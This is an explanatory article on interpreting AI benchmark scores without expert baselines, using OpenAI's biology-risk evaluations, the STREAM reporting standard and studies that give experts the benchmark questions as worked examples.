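# Comparing a model's benchmark score with expert performance when no expert baseline is reported

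## What a benchmark score means and what an expert baseline adds

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers and researchers use to compare AI systems. Developers usually publish a model report (also called a system card or model card) with each new model, listing its scores on a range of benchmarks. A reader may learn from it that the model answered 69% of the questions on a biology test correctly, but not whether a biologist would have managed 50% or 85%. Someone has to give biologists the same test to find that out. Many model reports contain no expert baseline, which is the measured performance of qualified people on the same tasks under stated conditions.

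A benchmark score is hard to interpret without an expert baseline. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological safety tests, gives the example of a model that scores 60%, where a reader cannot tell from the number alone how much real-world risk the model poses. According to *Best Practice*, guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, Japan and the European Union, evaluators need a baseline to judge whether even 10% is a strong or a poor result.

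### How a score comes about

*Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (LaCroix and Luccioni, 2022) describes a benchmark as a dataset combined with a metric. The people who run the test also make several other choices, each of which can change the score.

The first is the answer format, which largely determines the scoring rule. A question may offer fixed options, require one exact number or word, or allow a long free answer. Software can compare an option letter with an answer key, but a free answer needs a judge, now often another language model. *What Do We Expect from LLMs?* (Wang, 2026) used a language model to classify 14,767 papers that introduced or updated a benchmark. Among those from January to August 2026, 59.6% compared answers with a reference or computed a metric, 40.3% used a language model as judge, 28.4% ran the model's output or checked its effect on an environment,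 and 4.7% used human judges. The shares overlap because many papers combine methods. Wang did not check these labels by hand, so small differences deserve little weight, but human grading has clearly become rare.

A benchmark score also depends on how many attempts the model gets. Some evaluators report the share of tasks a model solves in a single try. Others report pass@k, which counts a task as solved if at least one of k tries succeeds. Both figures can be correct for the same model and still differ widely. For example, a model with a 30% chance of solving a problem on each independent try has an 83% chance of solving it at least once in five tries.

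A model's score also depends on its tools and computing budget. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the setup in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lets the model run Python code for up to 30 seconds per call and requires it to submit its answer through a separate tool. Many recent models also have an adjustable "reasoning effort", and higher settings generally raise the score and the cost. Evaluators call the work of finding good prompts, tools and settings "elicitation". Time, reference material and pay are likewise ways of eliciting an expert's best performance.

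### Chance level and ceiling

Two reference points come from the test itself and need no human participants. One is the chance level, the score that random guessing would earn. With five options per question, it is 20%. Errors in the answer key do not change it, because a random guess matches the keyed option one time in five whether or not that option is correct. Where the answer must match an exact number or expression, the chance level is close to zero. For this reason, *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) kept only exact-match questions in its study of models' reasoning in physics.

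The ceiling is the highest score a perfectly informed test-taker could expect. If a share e of the questions have a wrong answer in the key, this test-taker loses those marks by giving the true answer, so the ceiling is about 1 − e. It can be higher because some faulty questions have no correct option, and guesses on those will sometimes match the key. With five options and e = 10%, the ceiling would be 90% if every faulty question had a true answer among its options and 92% if none did.

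Besides wrong answer keys, *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) covers ambiguous questions, where the key accepts only one of several defensible answers, and grading faults, such as software that accepts "4" but rejects "4.00". All three deny marks to answers that deserve them, which lowers the highest score a model or expert can realistically reach.

Such errors are common. LaCroix and Luccioni cite an average of 3.3% wrong labels in widely used older datasets, and up to 10% in some. Newer and harder tests can be worse, presumably because few people are able to check the answers. In Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions, the team behind *The Answer Is Not the Argument* reviewed 99 physics questions closely and found 16 with an incorrect or unphysical reference answer. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, went through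 the whole exam: they confirmed 668 questions as released, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. One cannot read e directly from these counts, because the revisions also dealt with unclear wording and faulty worked solutions. The effect on scores is more informative. Eight leading models gained 7 to 10 percentage points on average on the corrected version, and 30 to 40 points on the questions whose text or answer had been wrong. (Zhai and colleagues used models' answers as one of their checks, which may have tilted some corrections in the models' favour.)

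In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The following month, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the set. If most of those errors made the official answer unreachable, the highest achievable score on the old version was closer to 60% than to 100%.

Errors in a benchmark's answer key limit the score a model can achieve. This limit matters most for strong models, because a larger share of their counted errors comes from mistakes in the key. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports that, for the five most accurate models on a group of image-recognition benchmarks, 42% to 48% of counted errors were on images flagged as mislabelled.

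Psychologists who design examinations have a formal version of both limits, called item response theory. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, applied it to the answers of 114 models on seven benchmarks. They write the probability that a model matches the key on one question as

P = c + (d − c) · σ(a(θ − b))

where θ is the model's ability, b the difficulty of the question, a how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and σ an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. For a very weak model P approaches c, which is usually the guessing rate but can be lower if a tempting wrong option draws answers away. For an arbitrarily strong model P approaches d. On a sound question d is close to 1. On questions with a wrong key Land and Bikel found that d tends to drop towards c, so that ability no longer helps. The average of c over all questions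 corresponds to the chance level of the test, and the average of d to its ceiling.

### The comparison between model and experts

Let m be the model's score and h the experts' score on the same test. A reader comparing them wants the difference m − h, which is positive if the model did better. If nobody has measured h, the test's design still gives a range for it, from the chance level to the ceiling, but that range is nearly always too wide to show who did better.

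On a hypothetical test with five options per question and errors in 10% of the answer key, a model scores 69%. Chance level is 20% and the ceiling is about 90%, so the expert score, h, could be anywhere between them.

| If the experts scored (h) | then m − h is |
|---|---|
| 20%, no better than guessing | +49 points |
| 50% | +19 points |
| 69% | 0 |
| 80% | −11 points |
| 90%, the ceiling | −21 points |

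The model may be far ahead of the experts or well behind them, unless its score m is at the ceiling or the chance level. A model at the ceiling cannot be behind the experts, and a model at the chance level is very unlikely to be ahead of them.

The score shows where the model falls between a guesser and a perfect test-taker. Someone who knows a share p of the answers on this test and guesses at the rest would expect to score 0.20 + 0.70p. The model's score of 0.69 gives p = 0.70, so by this simple estimate it knows 70% of the material. Experts may know half of the material or nearly all of it, depending on how specialised the questions are and whether they fall within each expert's field.

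The range also does not give the odds that the model outperforms experts. The part below 69% is more than twice as long as the part above, but this does not make the model a two-to-one favourite, because the arithmetic does not show that all values of h are equally likely.

Scores can also fall below the level of guessing or above the ceiling set by errors in the answer key. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, gave questions from nine benchmarks to 117 ordinary participants, whose answers agreed with the key 69.7% of the time on average. In one task, judging whether a remark was supportive, agreement was 45%, where guessing would give 50%. People are unlikely to be worse than chance at recognising support, so the key was probably doubtful. At the other end, Land and Bikel found one reward model (a model that rates the answers of other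 models) that agreed with wrong keys 78% of the time, against 38% for comparable models. Its training data may have included the test's answers, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to this kind of test. Either could raise a model's score above the ceiling without the model knowing more than anyone else.

An expert baseline replaces the range with a measured value of h, subject to sampling error from testing a limited number of people.

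### Four meanings of "expert level"

Even when the expert baseline h is known, "expert level" can refer to different claims. The weakest is that the model outscores the typical expert, which in practice means scoring above the median of the tested experts.

A stronger claim is that the model beats the best expert. This was the standard when IBM's Deep Blue played the chess champion Garry Kasparov and its Watson system faced Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) contrasts those matches with later claims about language tests, where researchers often estimated a vague "human baseline" and called any score above it superhuman. On six of the ten language tasks in SuperGLUE, the best systems outscored a human baseline set mostly by paid online workers, not specialists.

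A third claim is that the model does better than a group of experts working together, which depends heavily on how the group reaches its answers. If three experts each answer 80% of the questions correctly and make their mistakes independently, a majority of them will be right about 90% of the time, so a model at 85% scores higher than each expert but lower than their majority vote. Real experts tend to get the same questions wrong, which makes the gain from voting smaller. A discussion may also give a different result from a vote, because one member may persuade the others. SuperGLUE used an average of individual scores as the human figure for one task and a majority vote for most others.

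The last claim is that the model can do the expert's job. Even a perfect score on a question set does not establish this, because a job also involves choosing the problem, handling materials or clients, and noticing when something has gone wrong. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science treats testing whether a system can perform specialised tasks at a professional level as a separate kind of evaluation that needs domain experts to carry it out.

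A model that beats the best expert also beats the typical one, but it may still do worse than the group. The fourth claim does not follow from any of the other three.

### What makes a comparison fair

The difference m − h is meaningful only if both scores come from effectively the same test. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, ask researchers to give people and machines the same material and trials where possible, and to design the test so that neither side has an unfair advantage. For example, a test with hundreds of questions puts people at a disadvantage because they get tired and a model does not.

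In much of the older literature, humans and models did not answer the same set of questions. Declerck and colleagues point out that on most SuperGLUE tasks, the systems answered the full test while the humans answered a small sample of it, in one case 3% of the questions. The answer format also has to match. For its report on the o3 model, OpenAI turned ProtocolQA, a multiple-choice test about laboratory protocols, into an open-ended one to make it harder and more realistic. The change was reasonable, but a human score from the multiple-choice version no longer applies. The scoring rule and the number of attempts have to match too, so a model's best of five tries should not be compared with an expert's only try.

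Tools and effort are harder to equalise. If the model can search the web, the experts should be able to as well, and both sides need enough time to use it. McCaslin and colleagues warn that poorly motivated or poorly equipped participants produce an artificially low baseline, which makes the model look more capable, and in a safety test more dangerous, than it is. Declerck and colleagues suspect that something similar happened in a reading task that paid workers $3.60 an hour. Weak elicitation of the model lowers m, which makes the model look less capable than it is. Using identical prompts does not solve this, because a prompt that works badly for a given model is a poor test of what that model can do, so it is more sensible to aim for comparable effort on each side.

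LaCroix and Luccioni are more sceptical and think many human–machine comparisons are incoherent. In one of their examples, a doctor reading an X-ray gives a yes or a no, while a diagnostic model gives a degree of confidence, so the comparison can change depending on where the cut-off for "yes" is set. This objection is serious for such tasks, but weaker for a test with a fixed answer key where the human and the model each give one answer per question. Even on such a test, a model with a good score may still fail on simpler material.

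Readers can judge a human baseline only if the report describes how it was obtained. McCaslin and colleagues want any report with a human baseline to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, the time and resources they had, their incentives, and any difference between their test and the model's. They argue that "expert" alone is too vague, since it may include people whose expertise has little to do with the danger in question. *BetterBench* (2024), which rates the quality of benchmarks, likewise gives full marks on this point only to benchmarks whose makers state human performance and explain how they obtained it.

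### Why safety decisions depend on the comparison

Developers often define the thresholds in their safety policies in terms of what people can do. McCaslin and colleagues note that Anthropic and OpenAI both regard a system as high-risk if it could automate the work of a junior AI researcher or give a malicious novice substantial help in developing biological or chemical weapons.

Neither threshold is a benchmark score. The first is about doing a job, and the second is about how much difference a model makes to someone without training. Expert performance is indirectly relevant to the second. Dangerous work of this kind has so far required highly trained people, and a model that answers their questions as well as they do might supply part of what a novice lacks. Evaluators therefore often treat expert performance on a knowledge test as a warning line. When a developer reports m without h,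 as OpenAI did for some of its tests of o1-preview in 2024, outsiders cannot tell whether the model has reached that line. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer then explain why a human comparison was not feasible or not useful, and offer another reference point, such as the score of a more capable model or a threshold set in advance by a panel of experts.

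## Model reports that gave scores without an expert baseline

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, one of the first language models trained to reason at length before answering. The accompanying *o1 System Card* (2024) rated the model's biological risk as "medium", on a scale from low to critical, because the model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. A "high" rating would have meant that it could also give meaningful help to someone with only basic training, and OpenAI's own policy would have barred its release until the company reduced the risk. OpenAI concluded that o1-preview fell short of "high" because a novice would also need hands-on laboratory skills that "the models cannot replace".

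When OpenAI released the model, it was still developing a test that would take place in a real laboratory, so its evidence on laboratory skills came mainly from three multiple-choice tests. ProtocolQA has 108 questions about faults in laboratory protocols, and Cloning Scenarios has 33 about experiments that cut, join and copy DNA. Both belong to LAB-Bench, a set of biology benchmarks from the research organisation FutureHouse. OpenAI created the third test with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, and kept it private. It covers troubleshooting and tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that scientists learn at the bench or from colleagues and rarely write down.

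GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 66.7% on the tacit-knowledge test. o1-preview scored 69.1% before safety training and 66.7% after. OpenAI described the version without safety training as "non-trivially outperforming" GPT-4o. The company later said the test had 60 questions. If it was the same length in 2024, the 2.4-point lead amounts to one or two questions.

OpenAI published no expert score next to these results. This is odd, because in its overview of the tests it describes this one as a way to find out whether models can "answer as well as experts". Biologists did take part in another exercise in the same report, which compared long answers written by models and by experts, but it used different questions.

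### Righetti's two questions

The following month Luca Righetti, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, published an analysis of the three tests. (His employer had funded the two from FutureHouse.) OpenAI was using the tests to rule out a danger, which means arguing from a poor result that the model could not coach a novice through laboratory work. Righetti asked two questions about any test used in this way:

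- Is the test clearly easier than the real task?
- Does the model clearly fail it?

The argument works only if both answers are yes. If anything able to coach a novice could also pass the test, a model that fails the test cannot coach a novice. Failing a test harder than the real task shows much less, just as failing a surgeon's exam does not show that someone is unable to give first aid. Passing an easy test leaves open whether the model can do the real task.

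The expert baseline matters mostly for the second question, because a reader needs some idea of what a good score is before calling a score a failure. The table summarizes Righetti's verdicts.

| Test | o1-preview | Experts | Guessing | Clearly easier than helping a novice? | Did the model clearly fail? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | 81% | about 79% | 20% | Probably | No |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 69% | not reported | 25% | Hard to say | Impossible to tell |
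| Cloning Scenarios | 39% | 60% | 20% | Probably not | It was below experts and above guessing |

ProtocolQA was the test best suited to ruling out the danger. Its questions are about common protocols, and picking an answer from a list is easier than working out what went wrong in a real experiment, so a clear failure would have been solid evidence for OpenAI's conclusion. However, the final version of o1-preview scored 81%, about the same as the experts FutureHouse had tested with internet access. OpenAI did not mention the experts' result.

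The tacit-knowledge test was harder to assess, partly because OpenAI and Gryphon had published no example questions. Righetti thought it was harder than ProtocolQA and could still be useful evidence if a model clearly failed it, but he objected that nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether 69% was a failure. He pointed out that only 74% of the questions in GPQA, a graduate-level science test, had uncontroversially correct answers. In the virology part of MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, only 43% of questions were free of errors. If Gryphon's questions had similar problems, a score of 69% might match expert performance.

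This argument showed that the model could be at expert level, but not that it probably was. Answer keys vary widely in quality, and a controversial answer can still be right, so 74% is not a firm ceiling even for GPQA. Righetti claimed no more than that the model could be at expert level, which was enough for his purpose because OpenAI had the burden of showing that the model had failed. He also noted that an average can hide large differences between topics. A model that averages 66% might score 90% on some kinds of question and 40% on others, and its strongest topics could matter most for safety.

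Cloning Scenarios was the only one of the three tests where o1-preview was clearly behind the experts. The model scored 39.4%, about halfway between guessing and the expert score of 60%. FutureHouse thought its experts could have done better with more effort, which would make the gap wider. But the test does badly on Righetti's first question, because a single problem typically takes an expert 10 to 60 minutes with specialised software, and FutureHouse designed the questions to measure help for professional researchers. Some laboratory work that matters for safety may be easier or may not involve cloning.

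The gap on Cloning Scenarios is also less certain than it looks, because the test has only 33 questions. A score of 39.4% means 13 correct answers, with a 95% confidence interval of about 25% to 56%. Ties are also less surprising on such a short test, where each question is worth about three percentage points, though Righetti found it suspicious that four of the five models in the chart had exactly the same score.

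Righetti also pointed out that the test conditions differed. The experts had DNA software and could break a problem into smaller steps, while o1-preview had to answer in one go. A pilot study by the US AI Safety Institute gave models such software and found no clear effect on their cloning scores. Some older models appear to have beaten o1-preview on this test, including a version of Claude 3.5 that scored about 50%, so o1-preview may have been capable of more than 39%. Better set-ups can also appear months after a model's release. Righetti's example was a Google team that raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on a hacking benchmark from 5–25% to 75–100%. He suggested that developers forecast such gains, as Anthropic had done when it gave Claude 3 a 30% chance of reaching at least one of its warning levels within three months.

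A model's score on its own may also differ from what a person can do with its help. In an earlier OpenAI test with long biology questions, novices scored 20–30% with only the internet and 50–70% with both the internet and GPT-4o. In OpenAI's September report, GPT-4o alone scored close to zero on what seems to be the same test. This is weak evidence because the questions or grading may have changed between the two reports, but it suggests that a model that scores poorly alone may still help a novice.

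None of the three tests gave a clear yes to both questions. Righetti concluded that he could not tell whether o1-preview met OpenAI's definition of high risk, and he was not sure OpenAI could tell either. He did not claim that the model was dangerous. He credited OpenAI with publishing enough detail for outsiders to check its reasoning, which he said other companies mostly did not do.

### The expert scores of December 2024

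In December 2024 OpenAI published a report on the full o1 model, this time with two expert scores for the tacit-knowledge test, a median of 57% and a "consensus" score of 80%. All the models had scored above the expert median, but none had scored above the consensus.

Whether Righetti's objection was right therefore turned out to depend on the meaning of "expert". o1-preview's 69.1% was 12 points above the typical expert and 11 points below the experts' consensus. GPT-4o had also outscored the typical expert, by about 10 points, although OpenAI had rated its risk in this area as low. Readers of the September report could see that the two models had similar scores, but they couldn't know that both had outscored most of the people OpenAI regarded as experts.

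Righetti's reason for his suspicion, that faulty questions might be holding everyone's score down, looks less convincing in hindsight. If the experts' collective answers matched the key on 80% of questions, the key cannot have been as unreliable as the one for MMLU's virology section. Individual experts probably scored 57% mainly because the questions were obscure and no one person knew most of the answers. This would fit OpenAI and Gryphon's aim of writing questions that only people with direct experience of a procedure could answer.

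OpenAI did not define "consensus" in its account of the test in December, or say how many experts there were, what qualifications they had, how long they had or what they could look up. Almost two years later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) described the consensus baseline as "treating the most common expert response to each question as correct". Taken literally, this would give the experts 100% on every test. OpenAI presumably means that the most common response counts as the group's answer, which is then marked against the key.

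The number of experts is still missing, and it affects how impressive 80% is. Suppose that each expert has a 57% chance of getting any question right, makes mistakes independently and, when wrong, picks equally among the three other options. With ties broken at random, the most common answer would be right about 67% of the time with three experts, 77% with five and 84% with seven. A score of 80% could therefore come from a small panel whose members make different mistakes, or from a much larger one whose members have the same gaps in their knowledge. A model at 82% would be ahead of both, but beating the larger panel would be more notable because adding more experts of the same kind would hardly raise that panel's score.

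The comparison with the median expert may also have slightly favored the models. In September OpenAI scored them by "consensus@32", which normally means that the model answers each question 32 times and its most common answer counts, and it may have used the same method in December. The median expert presumably answered once. Asking a model repeatedly removes some careless errors, though it helps less than asking many people, because the model has the same knowledge each time.

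OpenAI kept the risk rating at medium after adding the new expert scores, and repeated its sentence about hands-on skills. It had better evidence for this than in September because the December report included harder troubleshooting tests. On a version of ProtocolQA that required written answers, every model scored below the median of the scientists OpenAI had recruited. On BioLP-Bench, another test of finding faults in protocols, o1-preview scored 36%, slightly below a published expert average of 38.4%.

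Expert scores also help a reader compare results from different tests. On two troubleshooting tests, the multiple-choice ProtocolQA and BioLP-Bench, o1-preview scored 81% and 36%, while experts scored about 79% and 38%. The model was therefore close to expert level on both, and its BioLP-Bench score was lower because that test was harder. Expert scores do not explain every discrepancy, however. GPT-4o and an early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had similar scores on ProtocolQA, at 53% and 48%, but scored 17% and 7% on BioLP-Bench. The two groups of experts also differed, with PhD-level scientists in one and graduate students in the other.

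In December, OpenAI still reported some scores with no human figure, including o1's 59% on a virology test and its results on 50 open-ended questions about tacit knowledge and 222 multiple-choice questions about nuclear engineering. In each case, OpenAI compared o1 with its own earlier models. On the nuclear questions, o1 beat GPT-4o by 20 points, which shows that the newer model knows more, but not whether either model knows as much as a nuclear engineer.

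### What STREAM asks for when there is no human baseline

Righetti turned his analysis into a checklist, and the STREAM reporting standard of 2025, which he co-wrote, draws heavily on it. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society while writing STREAM. Companies' safety policies and the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice include tests for dangerous capabilities, but in 2025 there was no widely used standard for reporting these tests.

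STREAM's requirement on thresholds covers Righetti's two questions. Developers should state which scores would count as strong evidence that a model has or lacks a dangerous capability, why, and whether they chose those scores before running the test. In the standard's worked example, a fictional developer says in advance that a score below 60%, the level of science undergraduates, would be strong evidence against expert-level skill at laboratory troubleshooting. A score above 60% would be only minor evidence that the model has the skill, because real laboratory work is harder than the test.

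STREAM asks a developer with no human baseline for a reason and another reference point. McCaslin and colleagues expect most valid reasons to be of two types:

- **A baseline is infeasible.** It would cost too much, break the law or put people at risk. The standard's example is a test covered by US export controls, where the developer could recruit only people with a certain legal status and would have to wait 6 to 12 months for approval.
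- **A baseline would be uninformative.** The tasks are trivially easy for people, or weaker models already score far above experts.

A short explanation earns partial credit. Full credit requires supporting details, such as a rough estimate of the cost or the source of the legal advice. "Too expensive" is an easy excuse, and readers can judge it only if they have a figure. The claim that models are already far ahead of experts also needs evidence from testing experts on the same benchmark or a similar one.

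The other reference point is the score of a more capable model, which only a developer whose model is behind the leading ones can use. For full credit, any developer must also explain why its reference point is suitable and what is uncertain about it.

OpenAI's tacit-knowledge result of September 2024 would have done poorly under STREAM's rules, which did not exist at the time. OpenAI gave no reason for leaving out an expert score, and its chart included only its own models for comparison. The option of comparing o1-preview with a stronger model would not have applied, because it was among the most capable models available.

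Under STREAM, a developer gets no credit for an expert baseline unless the model report includes it, even if the benchmark's creators have already published it. McCaslin and colleagues want readers to find all the evidence in one place. The rule seems reasonable given what happened with ProtocolQA. The experts' score was public, but readers of OpenAI's report had to know about it and look it up. If details are too sensitive to publish, STREAM allows developers to share them with an outside body, such as a government AI safety institute, and print that body's confirmation.

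The standard measures only how well a developer reports its tests. A developer could use a poor test, describe it fully and get a high grade. It also gets credit for giving a good reason for having no expert baseline, but that reason does not make the model's score easier to interpret.

### How three reports from 2025 measured up

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) graded three reports from spring 2025 against STREAM: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. These were among the most detailed reports at the time. Usually two of them graded each test separately before all three discussed the result, but only one did the first round for Gemini. They also invited the companies' safety teams to challenge their judgements. All three had co-written STREAM, so their grading was not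 an independent check of whether its criteria are the right ones.

No report did well throughout. On their best-documented tests, the o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied, the Claude Opus 4 report 11 of 23, and the Gemini 2.5 Pro report 5 of 19. Counting the best example of each criterion from any report, the reports together at least partly met 16 of 23, so Reed and colleagues think the companies could improve a good deal just by copying each other. For example, on a virology test that all three companies had used in some form, OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no labelled confidence intervals, while Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals but no human score.

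Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's results only with those of earlier Gemini models. Its chart showed that the new model did somewhat better than the old ones on each of six tests, but not whether it was far below expert level or well above it. Reed and colleagues redrew the chart with human expert scores from published papers. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher than the experts on three of the tests and was plausibly within the margin of error of the experts' scores on the other three. Google DeepMind could have included these expert scores without running any new experiments.

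Reed and colleagues acknowledge that the redrawn chart should be read with caution. On the virology test, the experts had to find every correct statement in a list, while Gemini 2.5 Pro only had to pick one correct answer, so the comparison makes the model look better than it was. The expert scores also came from three different papers. The chart is good evidence that Gemini was not far below expert level on these tests, but weak evidence of the exact gaps.

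Every report also failed to meet the same seven criteria. No developer included an example question, fully described its elicitation, or specified in advance what evidence would have changed its conclusion. Private tests are particularly hard to interpret without example questions. Anthropic described one private test, with 33 questions about biological weapons, in such general terms that Reed and colleagues could not tell whether it required recalling facts or planning and reasoning. Without an expert score or an example question, readers have almost no basis for judging a test's difficulty.

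### OpenAI's reports in 2026

OpenAI now gives expert scores for some of its most important biology tests. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), it treated all three GPT-5.6 models as high-risk in biology and chemistry. In August, it released updated versions of two of them, Sol and Luna, and described four tests it uses to decide whether a model reaches the high level. It had chosen an "indicative threshold" for each test based on how experts performed.

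| Test | Experts | Threshold | GPT-5.6, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, 350 questions | 36 virologists | 31%, close to the 80th percentile | Both models above |
| ProtocolQA with written answers, 108 questions | 19 scientists with PhDs and over a year of laboratory work | 54%, the 80th percentile | Both below; Sol best at 44% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, 60 questions | Number not given | 80%, the experts' consensus | Both above after adjusting for refusals; Luna best at 83% |
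| TroubleshootingBench, 156 questions | 12 scientists with PhDs | 36.4%, the 80th percentile | Both above |

This is much more useful than the September 2024 chart because it shows who the experts were on three of the four tests and which level of expert performance OpenAI chose. It still has gaps by STREAM's standard. For ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI does not state how much time the experts had, what they could look up or how it motivated them. Those conditions could easily change an expert score by several points, which on ProtocolQA could affect how far the models appear to be from the threshold.

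The choice of the 80th percentile also affects whether a model passes. It is a stricter standard than the median, since only about a fifth of the tested experts scored higher. On the written version of ProtocolQA, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 44%, below the threshold of 54%. But in December 2024 OpenAI reported a median expert score of 42% on this test, also from 19 scientists. Sol therefore scored slightly higher than the median expert on the only one of the four tests it did not pass.

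On the tacit-knowledge test, OpenAI reports that both models had now passed the 80% threshold, which none had reached in 2024. Models sometimes refuse to answer questions about dangerous biology, so OpenAI gives both an unadjusted score and one that counts every refusal as a correct answer, and it bases its claim on the second. Counting refusals as correct is a sensible precaution in a safety test, since someone might find a way around them. But it makes a comparison with experts too generous to the models, which would surely have got some of those questions wrong.

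How a developer counts refusals can change a model's score by as much as the difference between a typical expert's score and a good one's. Suppose a model gets 50 out of 100 questions right, gets 30 wrong and refuses 20. Its score is 50% if refusals count as wrong, 62.5% if the developer leaves them out and 70% if they count as correct. An expert who leaves 20 questions blank would normally get no marks for them.

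In the report on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, adjusting for refusals raises the model's TroubleshootingBench score from 48.44% to 63.46%. Astra scores above the experts' 36.4% with or without the adjustment. OpenAI thinks the test may be close to saturation, the point at which it no longer separates strong models, and is considering retiring it. The report also summarizes SecureBio's own tests of Astra. SecureBio, a nonprofit, left out refused questions, and the summary gives scores between 57.7% and 65.9% on four question sets, without human results for comparison.

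OpenAI also reports no human scores for the tests it uses for its "critical" level in biology, which covers abilities such as helping an expert to develop a new kind of threat. In the four tests used for Astra, models had to predict the results of laboratory experiments, such as how well variants of a protein would work. Most of the data was unpublished. OpenAI set the thresholds for three of the tests partly by surveying 14 outside experts, and for the fourth it took guidance from experts inside and outside the company. These experts gave opinions about what score would be worrying, but OpenAI reports no results from experts attempting the tasks. Astra scored below the threshold on all four tests.

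Leaving out human performance is easier to defend here than on a question-and-answer test. One of the tasks gives the model data on 5,000 protein sequences and asks it to predict measurements for 1,100 more. Unaided experts would do badly, and in practice they would use software. OpenAI provides a more relevant comparison for that task, a simple method based on an existing protein model. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, that method scored 0.288 and Astra scored 0.528, and the threshold is 0.600. The most informative human baseline would come from specialists with good software and several days to work, which would be expensive. Expense is an acceptable reason under STREAM for leaving out a human baseline, but OpenAI does not give it. It describes most of the thresholds as difficult to set and all of them as preliminary.

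A test that OpenAI retired with the same report shows why low scores also need a reference point. The model had to identify which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target. Exactly one always did, though the model was not told this. OpenAI's threshold was 30%. Astra scored 0% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6%, while picking one candidate at random each time would be right 20% of the time. Scores so far below chance suggest that the models were answering in some other way, perhaps by naming several candidates or none. They do not show that the models knew less about proteins than a person who guesses, and comparing them with an expert score of, say, 25% would have been misleading.

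OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the critical level in cybersecurity, based on automated benchmarks and assessments by specialists. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol but gives no score for human specialists. The missing baseline matters less than usual here because no specialist could have scored higher than 100%. OpenAI's definition of the critical level also depends on what a model can do without human help, not on whether it outperforms an expert.

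The more serious doubt about that score is whether Astra's training data included the answers. OpenAI found one case in which the model failed with the flaw it had been given but succeeded by recalling a different, public one. A specialist baseline would not have revealed this. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from flaws disclosed after the end of Astra's training data, on which the model found and used two previously unknown flaws. This is strong evidence of skill even without a human score, since the model cannot have memorised flaws that nobody had published. It does not show whether a good specialist would have found them with the same tools and time.

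## Studies in which experts answer the benchmark's questions

The most direct way to supply a missing expert baseline is to give experts the test. Researchers have done this for several of the biology benchmarks in the previous section, and for tests of general science and mathematics. In each study, the researchers have to decide who counts as an expert, which questions each person gets, what conditions the experts work under and how to combine their answers into one score. Two competent teams could make different choices and publish quite different expert scores for the same test.

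### Choosing the experts

GPQA, a graduate-level science test, shows how narrow expertise can be. People who held or were working towards a PhD in a question's field scored 65%. Highly trained people from other fields scored only 34%, even though they could search the web freely and spent more than half an hour on each question on average. Guessing among the four options would give 25%. A physicist with a doctorate is therefore not much better than a guesser on the hardest biology questions, and a baseline described only as "PhD-level" could fall anywhere between 34% and 65%.

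Even the right discipline may be too broad a criterion for choosing experts. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI built TroubleshootingBench by asking scientists with PhDs to write out laboratory procedures they had personally used. Those who started from a published procedure had to change at least several steps. The scientists then wrote three questions about each procedure by introducing an error and describing the failed result. After a review by independent experts, the test had 52 procedures and 156 questions.

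OpenAI gave these questions to 12 other scientists with PhDs, and the 80th percentile of their scores was 36.4%. The people who wrote the questions had the same qualifications but would surely have done much better on their own procedures. The 12 scientists lacked experience with those particular procedures, and the test was meant to measure that experience.

Money and location affect who takes part. FutureHouse used PhD-level scientists for LAB-Bench, but the baseline for BioLP-bench comes from graduate students because more senior people were too expensive. In March 2025, Epoch AI held a contest in Cambridge, Massachusetts, to obtain a human score on FrontierMath. The invitation, *FrontierMath competition*, offered mathematicians prizes and an acknowledgement in the resulting publication. About forty people took part, in eight teams of four or five. Participants had to show exceptional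 ability, for example through a PhD or a very strong record in undergraduate competitions.

According to Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?*, most teams were about half undergraduates and half subject experts. No team had experts in all four of the contest's advanced subjects. Most participants were local, and the Boston area has few specialists in mathematical analysis. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to disclose recruitment details like these if they could bias the sample, such as when all the experts come from one research group.

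### Assigning the questions

In the simplest design, every participant answers every question, which works well when the questions are short and need no special knowledge. For example, *VISTA* (2026), a paper on AI systems that play visual games, reports that 16 adults with at least a bachelor's degree each answered all 388 visual puzzles in *BabyVision*. But few laboratory scientists would agree to work through several hundred difficult problems, so researchers tend to give each expert either a sample of the questions or only those in the expert's specialty. A random sample is about as difficult as the whole test, but the questions in one specialty may be easier or harder.

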